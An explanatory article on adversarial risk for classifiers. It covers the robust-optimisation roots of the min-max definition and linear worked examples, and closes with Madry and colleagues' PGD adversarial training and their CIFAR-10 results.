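# Adversarial risk as robust optimisation: worst-case loss in metric spaces and under very large sets of corruptions

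## What are adversarial loss and adversarial risk?

Adversarial risk measures how badly a classifier performs when somebody may tamper with its inputs. It is calculated by taking the worst outcome that tampering within stated limits could cause for each input, then averaging over the data. Researchers in machine learning and statistical learning theory use it both as a training objective and to evaluate finished models. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that most later work uses. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many training examples are needed to make adversarial risk small.

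### Classifiers and standard risk

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label. For example, the input might be an email and the label "spam" or "not spam", which theorists write as 1 and 0. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 when f(x) differs from the correct label y and 0 when they agree. Training a neural network requires a smoother loss, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

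Inputs and labels come in pairs (x, y), and the theory assumes that each pair is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution D. The standard risk of f is its expected loss on such a draw:

standard risk of f = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

Here E is the average over D. With the 0-1 loss, standard risk is the probability of an error. The learner cannot compute this risk exactly because D is unknown, but does have a training set of m pairs. In the usual method, empirical risk minimisation, the learner chooses the classifier with the lowest average loss on those pairs. The candidates come from a set fixed in advance, called the hypothesis class, such as all neural networks of a certain architecture.

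The recipe finds classifiers with low standard risk, but these often can't withstand an adversary. An adversarial example is an ordinary input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers first met the problem in spam filters and malware detectors, as Schmidt and colleagues recount, and later in image classifiers, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to see.

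A classifier can make almost no errors on fresh data and still be easy to fool. Schmidt and colleagues point out that both can be true as long as adversarial examples have a small total probability under D. A camera would almost never produce a photograph with a carefully computed pattern of faint noise added, so such images contribute almost nothing to the standard risk. Every natural image could have a misclassified point right beside it, and the classifier's standard risk could still be zero.

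### The perturbation map, metrics and balls

To define a risk that counts such points, we have to specify what the adversary may do. The perturbation map U does this by assigning to each input x a set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may put in its place. This set must be limited, because if it contained every possible input, the adversary could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, and any classifier that ever uses both labels would fail on every example.

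The commonest limit is a distance. A metric on a set of inputs is a function dist that gives each pair of points a number of at least zero, under these conditions:

- dist(a, b) is zero exactly when a and b are the same point;
- dist(a, b) equals dist(b, a);
- dist(a, c) is never more than dist(a, b) + dist(b, c), so a detour through b cannot shorten the trip.

A metric space is a set together with a metric. The closed ball of radius ε around x consists of all points x′ with dist(x, x′) ≤ ε. If U(x) is this ball, the adversary can move any input by up to ε.

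An image can be represented as a list of d pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Two metrics dominate the literature. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any pixel. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is therefore a cube, in which each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, describe this ball as a standard choice for modelling changes that the eye does not notice.

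The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls permit different tampering. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If ε is 0.1 in the ℓ∞ metric, an adversary can shift every pixel by 0.1, which moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An ℓ2 ball of radius 2.8 therefore contains the whole ℓ∞ ball. It also contains images in which seven pixels have flipped from black (0) to white (1), since √7 is about 2.65. The ℓ∞ ball excludes these images because it allows no pixel to change by more than 0.1.

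Both distances come from norms, which measure the length of a vector; the distance between two images is the length of their difference. The edit distance between two strings of text is a metric that doesn't come from a norm. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. It meets all the conditions above, but strings can't be subtracted from each other or multiplied by one half, as vectors can. Its balls are finite but grow fast. With a 26-letter alphabet, the ball of radius 1 around "cash" already has 231 members: the word itself, 100 substitutions, 4 deletions and 126 distinct insertions.

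Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, note that researchers have moved on from small ℓp balls to rotations, translations, and even added fog or snow. An arbitrary map U can describe all of these, but it has no notion of size, so "a slightly larger perturbation" has no meaning. A metric defines size and still covers a wide variety of cases through the choice of dist. Below, "perturbation" means a change that a metric measures, and "corruption" means any replacement in U(x), whether or not a metric is involved.

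### The definition

The adversarial loss of f on an example (x, y) is the largest loss the adversary can cause there:

adversarial loss = max { loss(f(x′), y) : x′ ∈ U(x) }

The adversarial risk is its expectation:

adversarial risk of f = E[ max { loss(f(x′), y) : x′ ∈ U(x) } ]

With the 0-1 loss, the adversarial loss is 1 if f assigns a label other than y to at least one member of U(x), and 0 otherwise. The risk is then the probability of drawing an example that the adversary can cause f to misclassify, which Schmidt and colleagues call the robust classification error. This definition always compares f's output with y, the label of the unaltered input, but some other definitions of the risk do not.

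If U(x) contains only x, the adversary cannot change the input, and the formula reduces to standard risk. A ball always contains its centre, so with balls the adversarial risk is at least as large as the standard risk, and every ordinary error counts in both. When U(x) is infinite, a general loss may have no largest value on it, so mathematicians use the supremum (the least upper bound) instead of the maximum. The 0-1 loss takes only two values, so its supremum and maximum are equal.

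Mądry and colleagues stress that a small adversarial risk limits the harm from every attack that stays inside U. An experiment with a particular attack gives only a lower bound on the adversarial loss, because a better attack may do more harm. The adversarial loss itself is the maximum over every replacement in U(x), including those that no known attack finds. If the adversarial risk with the 0-1 loss is zero, then no attack that stays inside U works, except on a set of examples of probability zero. This guarantee requires finding the maximum, or at least bounding it from above.

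On a training set, the average adversarial loss over the m examples replaces the expectation. Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) chooses the hypothesis that minimises this average. It is the theoretical counterpart of the min-max problem that practitioners try to solve when they train networks against attacks.

### Six points on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers, with dist(a, b) = |a − b|, and the classifier returns 1 for inputs of 5 or more and 0 for inputs below 5. Let D put probability 1/6 on each of six examples, and let ε be 1.

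| Input x | Label y | Output at x | Where the adversary can move x | 0-1 loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 to 5.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 to 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 to 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 to 10 | 0 | 0 |

The standard risk is 1/6 because the classifier misclassifies only the example at 8. The adversarial risk is 2/6 because the adversary can also move the example at 4.5 across the threshold.

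Moving the threshold to 5.75 leaves the standard risk at 1/6 but lowers the adversarial risk to 1/6, because 4.5 can rise no higher than 5.5 and 7 can fall no lower than 6. The examples at 4.5 and 7 are 2.5 apart, so once ε reaches 1.25, every threshold misclassifies at least one of them in the worst case. At ε = 2, every threshold has an adversarial risk of at least 2/6.

### Why the maximum stands inside the expectation

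The formula takes the average after the adversary has seen each randomly drawn example (x, y) and the classifier, and has picked the most harmful x′ for that example. If the adversary had to commit to a single change before seeing any data, the maximum would go outside the average.

The order in which we take the maximum and the average can change the answer. Suppose the threshold is still 5.75, ε is 2, and the adversary must add the same number s, between −2 and 2, to every input. Adding 2 makes 4.5 misclassified, while 8 stays wrong and 7 stays correct. Subtracting 2 makes 7 misclassified, while 8 stays wrong and 4.5 stays correct. Either way the error is 2/6, and no other s gives a higher error. An adversary who can choose a different change for each input moves 4.5 up and 7 down, and with 8 still wrong the error is 3/6. In general, the average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum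 of the averages, because an adversary who can choose a change for each example could always choose the same one every time.

An intermediate adversary chooses one shift for each class. Shifting label 0 up by 2 and label 1 down by 2 also reaches 3/6 here. Schmidt and colleagues remark that their lower bound on the data required holds even for this weaker kind of adversary.

The training data are random as well, so it also matters whether the adversary chooses x′ before or after training. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, studied classifiers trained by RERM in cases where some hypothesis has zero adversarial risk. If the adversary must choose x′ without knowing which training set the learner will draw, its chance of success shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. That chance need not shrink at all if the adversary chooses after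 seeing the trained classifier, which is the case adversarial risk describes.

### Altered inputs and altered training data

Here the adversary acts only at test time, when the trained classifier is in use. The training examples are drawn from D and are not tampered with. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies this as evasion. Its examples include stop signs that a vision system mistakes for speed limit signs and glasses that cause a system to misidentify the wearer.

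Poisoning is a different attack, in which the adversary tampers with the training set. On the line, an evader moves the point 4.5 to 5.5 without changing the threshold, whereas a poisoner adds false examples to the training set so that the learner puts the threshold in the wrong place. Low adversarial risk does not protect against poisoning, and results on how much data is needed to achieve low risk assume an unpoisoned training set. Poisoning has a separate theory, which Montasser traces to a 1993 model of malicious noise.

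### How many examples learning takes

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of training examples m needed to guarantee, for any distribution D and with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose risk is within α of the best in the hypothesis class. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

For thresholds on a line, one can work out a sufficient m by hand. Suppose some threshold t* labels everything correctly, and the learner places its threshold at the smallest training input with label 1. Its only mistakes then lie between t* and that input. For the risk to exceed α, all m training examples must fall outside an interval just above t* that has probability at least α. The chance of this is at most (1 − α)^m, which is below e^(−αm), so m = ln(1/δ)/α examples are enough. For example, 300 examples are enough for a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

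The general theory replaces this hand calculation with a single number for the whole hypothesis class. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some hypothesis in the class produces exactly that assignment. The VC dimension v, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have v = 1 because a single point can get either label, depending on which side of it the threshold falls, but no threshold can give 1 to a and 0 to b when a < b.

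Without an adversary, v almost completely determines the sample complexity. If some hypothesis has zero risk (the realisable setting), a number of examples proportional to (v + log(1/δ))/α is enough, and Hanneke and Shaeiri note that matching lower bounds exist. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that in the agnostic setting, which makes no such assumption, the number required lies between two constant multiples of (v + log(1/δ))/α².

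For thresholds, an adversary with radius ε does the most harm by pushing inputs with label 0 up by ε and inputs with label 1 down by ε, whatever the threshold is. The learner can make those shifts in the training set and then minimise the ordinary 0-1 loss, so the earlier analysis still applies, with the same v and m. This method doesn't work for neural networks, because the most harmful replacement for an image depends on the weights, so it changes as training updates them.

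## What did the definition take from robust optimisation?

The min-max form is older than machine learning. Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald through robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must still work when the data behind them are wrong.

### Wald's game against Nature

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered an experimenter who has to act on observations from an unknown distribution F. In one of Wald's examples, an inspector tests a sample from a batch of goods and then accepts or rejects the whole batch, without knowing what proportion is defective. Each decision rule δ has a risk r(F, δ), the expected loss from using δ when F is the true distribution. An experimenter who knew how probable each F was could average over them. For the case where nobody knows, Wald studied the minimax rule, the δ with the smallest value of

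max over F of r(F, δ)

Wald outlined the idea in 1939 and by 1945 had connected it to John von Neumann's theory of two-player games. In this game, Nature chooses F, the experimenter chooses δ, and the experimenter's loss is Nature's gain. Wald admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want to maximise the experimenter's risk, but thought it reasonable for the experimenter to behave as if it did.

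Adversarial risk needs no such excuse, since spammers really do want the filter to fail. But its adversary plays a different game. Wald's Nature picks one distribution for the whole problem, without knowing the experimenter's choice. The adversary leaves the distribution D alone and replaces individual inputs after seeing the classifier. (Opponents who choose a whole distribution survive in distributionally robust optimisation.)

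### Uncertainty sets and robust counterparts

Robust optimisation applies worst-case reasoning to the numbers in an optimisation problem. A linear program minimises a linear cost subject to linear constraints, and many of its coefficients are measurements or forecasts. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) gives the example of PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint has coefficients such as −15.79081, which nobody could plausibly know to seven digits. If the coefficients are off by just 0.1%, the solution that was optimal for the original values can violate that constraint by 450% of its right-hand side. Random errors of the same size break the constraint half the time, and the average violation is 125%.

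The remedy starts with an uncertainty set U, which contains every value of the data that the planner wants to guard against. It then replaces the original problem with a robust counterpart, in which a solution must satisfy the constraints for every value in U and is scored by the highest objective value that any of them produces. Guarding against 0.1% errors raised the optimal objective value by less than 1% for PILOT4 and the other problems in the same test library.

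Ben-Tal and colleagues list three assumptions behind this scheme:

- The planner must fix the decision before the true data appear.
- The planner answers for the consequences only if the data fall inside U.
- Inside U, no violation of a constraint is tolerable.

Adversarial risk keeps the first two assumptions. The learner fixes the classifier before the adversary moves, and a classifier with zero adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 may fail at 0.11. Adversarial risk drops the third assumption because it is an average, so a few failures are acceptable.

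Allen Soyster published an early version of robust linear programming in 1973, but the field grew quickly only in the late 1990s, with work by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and by El Ghaoui and co-workers, and with faster algorithms for convex problems. (A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so any local minimum is also global.) In *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example that looks a lot like an adversarial example. They computed the stiffest possible design for a cantilever arm under a given load. A force a tenth as large, in an unlucky direction, raised the arm's compliance, a measure of how far it gives way, to over 3,000 times the value for the intended load. A robust design cut the worst-case compliance to almost the original value and was only 0.24% more compliant under the intended load.

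### Making one uncertain constraint solvable

A robust counterpart usually has infinitely many constraints, one for each member of U. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore required a way to rewrite it as a problem of manageable size.

Suppose a workshop makes two liquids. A litre of the first takes 2 hours of machine time, a litre of the second takes 1 hour, and 10 hours are available. Making 4 litres of the first and 2 of the second uses exactly 10 hours. But if each of the two times could be off by 0.2 hours, the plan might need 2.2 × 4 + 1.2 × 2 = 11.2 hours. There are infinitely many possible pairs of times, yet the planner only has to check the worst one. If z₁ and z₂ are the quantities, the robust constraint is

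2z₁ + z₂ + 0.2(|z₁| + |z₂|) ≤ 10

A plan of 3.5 and 1.9 litres passes, at 9.98 hours.

The same step works for any norm. Write the uncertain coefficients as a + u, where a is the estimate and u is an error of length at most ρ. The constraint (a + u)·z ≤ b holds for every such u exactly when it holds for the u that makes u·z largest. That largest value is ρ times the dual norm of z, which has the definition

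‖z‖* = max { u·z : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 }

So the single constraint a·z + ρ‖z‖* ≤ b replaces the whole infinite family of constraints. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, which is the bracketed term in the workshop's constraint. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) surveys such results. Errors in an ℓ∞ ball leave a linear program linear, while errors in an ℓ2 ball turn it into a second-order cone program, which is also convex and can be solved with standard software.

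But the survey also reports that the robust counterpart of a general convex problem is intractable. For convex quadratic constraints, the counterpart can be solved efficiently when the uncertainty set U is a single ellipsoid, but it is NP-hard when U is an intersection of several ellipsoids, so no efficient algorithm exists for that case unless P = NP.

Robust optimisation offers different ways to choose the size of U. In Soyster's model, every coefficient could take its worst value at once. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim later allowed at most Γ coefficients to deviate. If the errors are independent and symmetric, a plan that withstands any Γ deviations among n uncertain coefficients fails with probability at most e^(−Γ²/2n). With n = 100 and Γ = 30, that is about 1.1%. A planner facing random errors can therefore choose a much smaller set than one containing every possible error. This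 reasoning doesn't apply to an adversary, who has both the ability and the incentive to coordinate all 100 errors.

### The linear classifier, worked in full

A linear classifier fits this scheme exactly. Let the labels y be −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, and let the classifier return the sign of w·x, where w is a vector of weights. The margin of an example, y(w·x), is positive when the classifier is right. The weights are the decision, and the input x corresponds to the uncertain coefficients.

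The adversary replaces x with x + δ, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The new margin is

y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) + y(w·δ)

Only the last term depends on δ. The ball contains −δ whenever it contains δ, so the sign of y makes no difference, and the lowest value of the last term is −ε‖w‖*. Therefore

worst margin over the ε-ball = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖*

In the ℓ∞ ball, the adversary reaches this value by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of y times that coordinate's weight. In the ℓ2 ball, the best move is a step of length ε along −yw.

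Take w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.4. The margin is then 2 − 1 = 1.

| Ball | Dual norm of w | Worst input | Worst margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 + 1 = 3 | (0.6, 1.4) | 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 | error |
| ℓ2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (0.64, 1.18) | 1 − 0.4 × √5 ≈ 0.11 | still correct |

The ℓ∞ adversary succeeds once ε exceeds 1/3, whereas the ℓ2 adversary needs more than 1/√5, or about 0.45.

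The formula also shows why small changes to each pixel can have a large effect in high dimensions. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.1 × (784 × 0.01) = 0.784. If each pixel instead went up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the margin would typically change by about 0.028. The worst-case change is larger by a factor of 28, the square root of the number of pixels.

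To train such a classifier, the learner needs a convex loss. A common one is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero only for margins of at least 1. Since it never rises as the margin grows, the adversary does the most harm at the worst margin, and the adversarial loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ε‖w‖*)

This is convex in w. RERM with the hinge loss is therefore a convex problem with no adversary left in it.

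### Robustness as regularisation

The term ε‖w‖* resembles the penalty used to train a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of w. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation, and it is usually done to stop the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training set. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that training an SVM with this penalty is equivalent to solving a robust optimisation problem, though with a different uncertainty set from the one in adversarial risk.

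In their problem, the adversary has a single budget c for the whole training set and may divide it among the examples in any way, so long as the lengths of all the perturbations add up to at most c. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, then

worst total hinge loss = ordinary total hinge loss + c‖w‖*

Moving one example a distance s raises its hinge loss by at most s‖w‖*, so the whole budget can't add more than c‖w‖*. The adversary reaches that bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, whose hinge loss is already positive and rises the further the adversary moves it. The condition on the data ensures that such an example exists whatever w is. Without it, part of the budget may be wasted on examples with margins above 1, and the penalty is only an upper bound on the added loss.

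Adversarial risk gives each example its own set of perturbations. The penalty is then inside each example's hinge loss, where it has no effect on examples with large enough margins. Suppose three training examples have margins of 5, 1 and −1 under the weights w = (2, −1), and we measure perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm, so ‖w‖* = 3.

| Margin | Ordinary hinge loss | Radius 0.4 for each example | Shared budget of 0.4 | Shared budget of 1.2 |
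|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Total | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

The worst-case loss is higher under the separate sets than under a shared budget of 0.4, because the separate sets include every corruption that budget allows. It is lower than under a shared budget of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which also allows corruptions outside the separate sets. The gap between separate sets of radius c and a shared budget of c widens with the number of examples m, because the separate sets allow a total movement of mc.

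Xu and colleagues call separate sets overly conservative because they let all the examples move in the worst direction at once. That criticism is fair for noise but less convincing for attacks, since disguising one email doesn't limit a spammer's ability to disguise the next. An ordinary SVM therefore has some built-in robustness, but its penalty doesn't amount to minimising adversarial risk. The shared budget is more useful for explaining why SVMs do well on fresh data. By treating the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set, Xu and colleagues give a new proof, without using the VC dimension, that the error of a broad class of SVMs approaches the lowest possible as data accumulate.

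### Features deleted at test time

Other researchers had already trained classifiers against a separate worst case for each example. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let the adversary delete up to K features of each input by setting them to zero, as happens when camera pixels fail or spammers leave out telltale words. The set of allowed corruptions is not defined as a ball around the input, and it can be very large. There are more than 10^79 ways to delete 50 pixels from a 784-pixel image.

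For a linear classifier, the worst deletion is easy to find. Each feature adds y times its weight times its value to the margin, so the adversary deletes the K features with the largest contributions. With w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1) and y = +1, the contributions are 2 and −1, and deleting the first feature lowers the margin from 1 to −1. Globerson and Roweis used duality again to turn the training problem into a quadratic program that standard software can solve.

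Globerson and Roweis also considered an adversary who must delete the same K features from every example. This adversary is weaker, since its uncertainty set is smaller, but the problem appears to be harder to solve. The best deletion depends on all the hinge losses together, and sorting no longer finds it. They knew of no efficient method except trying every combination when there are few enough.

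The experiments used classifiers trained on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, with 50 examples of each digit, and tested on images with up to 150 pixels deleted. The robust classifier's error rose less than an SVM's. On a public set of spam emails, it did better even with nothing deleted. However, the deleted pixels were chosen at random, so the digit experiment measured how well worst-case training handles random deletion, not the adversarial risk. The best K was also well below the number of pixels deleted. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels deleted, it was about 25.

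Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, objected that worst cases are rare in practice and that training against them takes a lot of computation. They instead minimised the average loss over random corruptions, and their classifiers beat Globerson and Roweis's method on digits with missing pixels. Their argument is good for random damage, but an average over random deletions doesn't limit the loss a deliberate attacker can cause. Their survey of earlier work also shows that the worst-case approach had expanded beyond deleted features before deep networks became dominant. By 2008, Choon Hui Teo and co-workers had extended it to rotations and translations of images.

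### What carried over to neural networks

Mądry and colleagues kept three things from robust optimisation: the set of allowed perturbations, the worst case over that set, and the guarantee that comes with it. *Learning to Learn from Mistakes* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) also keeps the vocabulary, defining the uncertainty set as an ε-ball in a metric space and calling the min-max training problem the "robust counterpart" of learning. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, however, meant a robust counterpart to be a problem one could solve, and with neural networks it isn't.

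The same linear calculation can approximate the worst case for a neural network. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack on neural networks, in effect treats the network as linear near x. It moves every coordinate of the input by ε in the direction that increases the loss according to the gradient at x. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a one-step scheme for the inner maximisation. On a linear classifier it finds the exact worst case, which in the example above is the point (0.6, 1.4).

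On a network it can miss, even in one dimension. Consider a tiny network with two hidden units and the score

max(0, x) + 3 max(0, −x) − 1

Let the input be x = 0.1 with label −1, and let ε be 0.5. The score at x is −0.9, so the network is correct. The gradient points to the right, and a full step leads to 0.6, where the score is −0.4 and the network is still correct. At the other end of the interval, −0.4, the score is 0.2 and the network is wrong. The score has a local maximum at each end, and the gradient at x leads to the lower one.

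Repeated gradient steps from several starting points, as in projected gradient descent, search the ball more thoroughly but can still miss the worst input. They therefore give only a lower bound on the worst-case training loss, whereas the linear classifier's counterpart gave the exact value. Even if the learner could find the worst input every time, choosing the weights would still be a non-convex problem, as it is in ordinary training.

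## How do Madry et al. train a network to minimise adversarial risk?

For a linear classifier, duality turns the adversary into a penalty term. This does not work for neural networks, so Mądry and colleagues search for the worst input numerically. They repeatedly attack the network, then adjust its weights to reduce the loss on the inputs the attack found. This method, called adversarial training, already existed in 2017, but they presented it as a way to solve a precise optimisation problem, used a stronger attack than most earlier work, and studied how close that attack comes to the true worst case.

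### The saddle point problem

Let θ stand for the network's weights and L(θ, x, y) for its cross-entropy loss on an example. If the adversary can add any perturbation δ from an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the problem is

min over θ of E[ max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε } ]

The expectation is the adversarial risk with cross-entropy loss. Mądry and colleagues call minimising this risk a saddle point problem and split it into two parts. In the inner maximisation, the adversary looks for the δ that gives the highest loss with the weights fixed, which is the same as attacking a trained network. In the outer minimisation, the learner chooses weights to minimise the average of this highest loss.

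Earlier defences can be seen as rougher solutions to the same problem. Many added examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to the training data, which amounts to solving the problem with FGSM's linear approximation in place of the true loss. Training against several attacks comes closer to the true maximum loss because it compares more candidate inputs.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues replace the single step with many small ones. Their attack is projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative of the loss, so it climbs the loss itself:

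1. Start at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step η, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest value within ε. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2 until a fixed number of steps is complete.

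In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + η · sign ∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y) )

On MNIST, Madry et al. took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Their other dataset, CIFAR-10, contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained on it with 7 steps of size 2 and ε = 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, that radius is 8/255, or about 0.03.

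On the tiny network from the previous section, a random start can let PGD succeed where FGSM failed. FGSM ended at 0.6, the wrong end of the interval from −0.4 to 0.6. PGD also ends there if it starts above zero, but if it starts below zero, it reaches −0.4 and succeeds. Since 40% of the interval lies below zero, one run succeeds with probability 0.4, and 20 independent runs all fail with probability 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000.

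An image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so Mądry and colleagues could not check the loss at every point in the ball and sampled it instead. For five example images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the losses there were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. This held for networks with ordinary training and with adversarial training. If nearly all the maxima have about the same loss, finding any one of them is almost as good as finding the highest.

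Madry et al. acknowledged that an isolated maximum with much higher loss could still exist. If only one start in a million led to it, 100,000 restarts would miss it about 90% of the time. They conjectured that such maxima are hard to find for any first-order adversary, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. They compared restricting the adversary to gradients with the assumption in cryptography that an attacker has limited computing time.

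### The training loop and Danskin's theorem

Training uses PGD inside ordinary stochastic gradient descent. For each small batch of examples, the learner runs PGD on every image and keeps the original labels. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images and takes a step against that gradient. One PGD run per image is enough, because the image gets a new random start each time it comes up. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training iteration with a 10-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one.

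The loop treats the perturbed images as fixed data when it updates the weights, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives conditions under which this is correct. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example and φ(θ) for its maximum over all allowed δ. Suppose the set of allowed δ is compact, as a closed ball is, and that g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then, as θ moves in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

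φ′(θ; h) = max { h · ∇θ g(θ, δ) : δ attains the maximum at θ }

If only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to ∇θ g(θ, δ*). The learner can then find δ*, hold it fixed and differentiate g with respect to θ.

Networks don't meet several of these conditions. Many contain rectified linear units, which compute max(0, z) and have a kink at zero, so the gradient isn't continuous. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only local maxima, but they argue that the theorem still applies to a smaller set of perturbations within which the local maximum is the global one, so a step at least makes progress against an adversary confined to that set.

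They also argued that the worst perturbation needn't be unique, because if several tie, a step against the gradient at any one of them should still lower φ, provided that gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false. Cevher's *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives a short counterexample. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ maximises g. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and the step against it makes θ negative, which raises |θ|. Madry et al. had shown that φ rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink φ can rise in both directions.

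In that example θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no step could have helped. With two weights, the rule can fail even when a good step exists. Suppose two perturbations A and B have these losses:

- loss under A = 1 + θ₁ + 2θ₂
- loss under B = 1 + θ₁ − 2θ₂

At θ = (0, 0) they tie at 1. A step against A's gradient, with step size 0.1, gives θ = (−0.1, −0.2). A's loss falls to 0.5, but B's rises to 1.3, so the worst loss goes up. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), with the same step size, lowers both losses to 0.9. Latorre and colleagues proposed a training method that looks for such combinations of gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as weighting the gradients from a finite set of adversarial examples to approximate the steepest direction.

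Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near-ties have the same effect if the step is large enough, and the restart experiment found many distinct maxima with nearly equal losses. Yet PGD training seems to work despite this weakness in its original justification. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training does better than their method on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling a network's internal values, and that current theory can't explain why.

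Simpler models give reasons for both caution and optimism:

- Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that if learner and adversary take turns playing their best response, they may never settle down, even when the classifier is linear and the game has a unique, robust equilibrium.
- Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studied a linear regression problem in which the inner maximum has an exact formula. No constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the best weights there, although one does without the adversary if the data have no noise.
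- Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, did prove that PGD training succeeds for two-layer networks, but only with a different loss for the attack and data that a linear classifier can separate.

### Results in 2017

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and attacked each version with ε = 8/255. These are its accuracies on the test images:

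| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

After ordinary training, the network's accuracy under the strongest attack was only 3.5%. The network trained against FGSM classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, but PGD fooled it every time because it had fitted only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces. PGD training raised accuracy under the strongest attack to 45.8% and reduced accuracy on unaltered images by about 8 points. The PGD-trained network did better against attackers without access to it, correctly classifying 64.2% of PGD images made on a separately trained copy.

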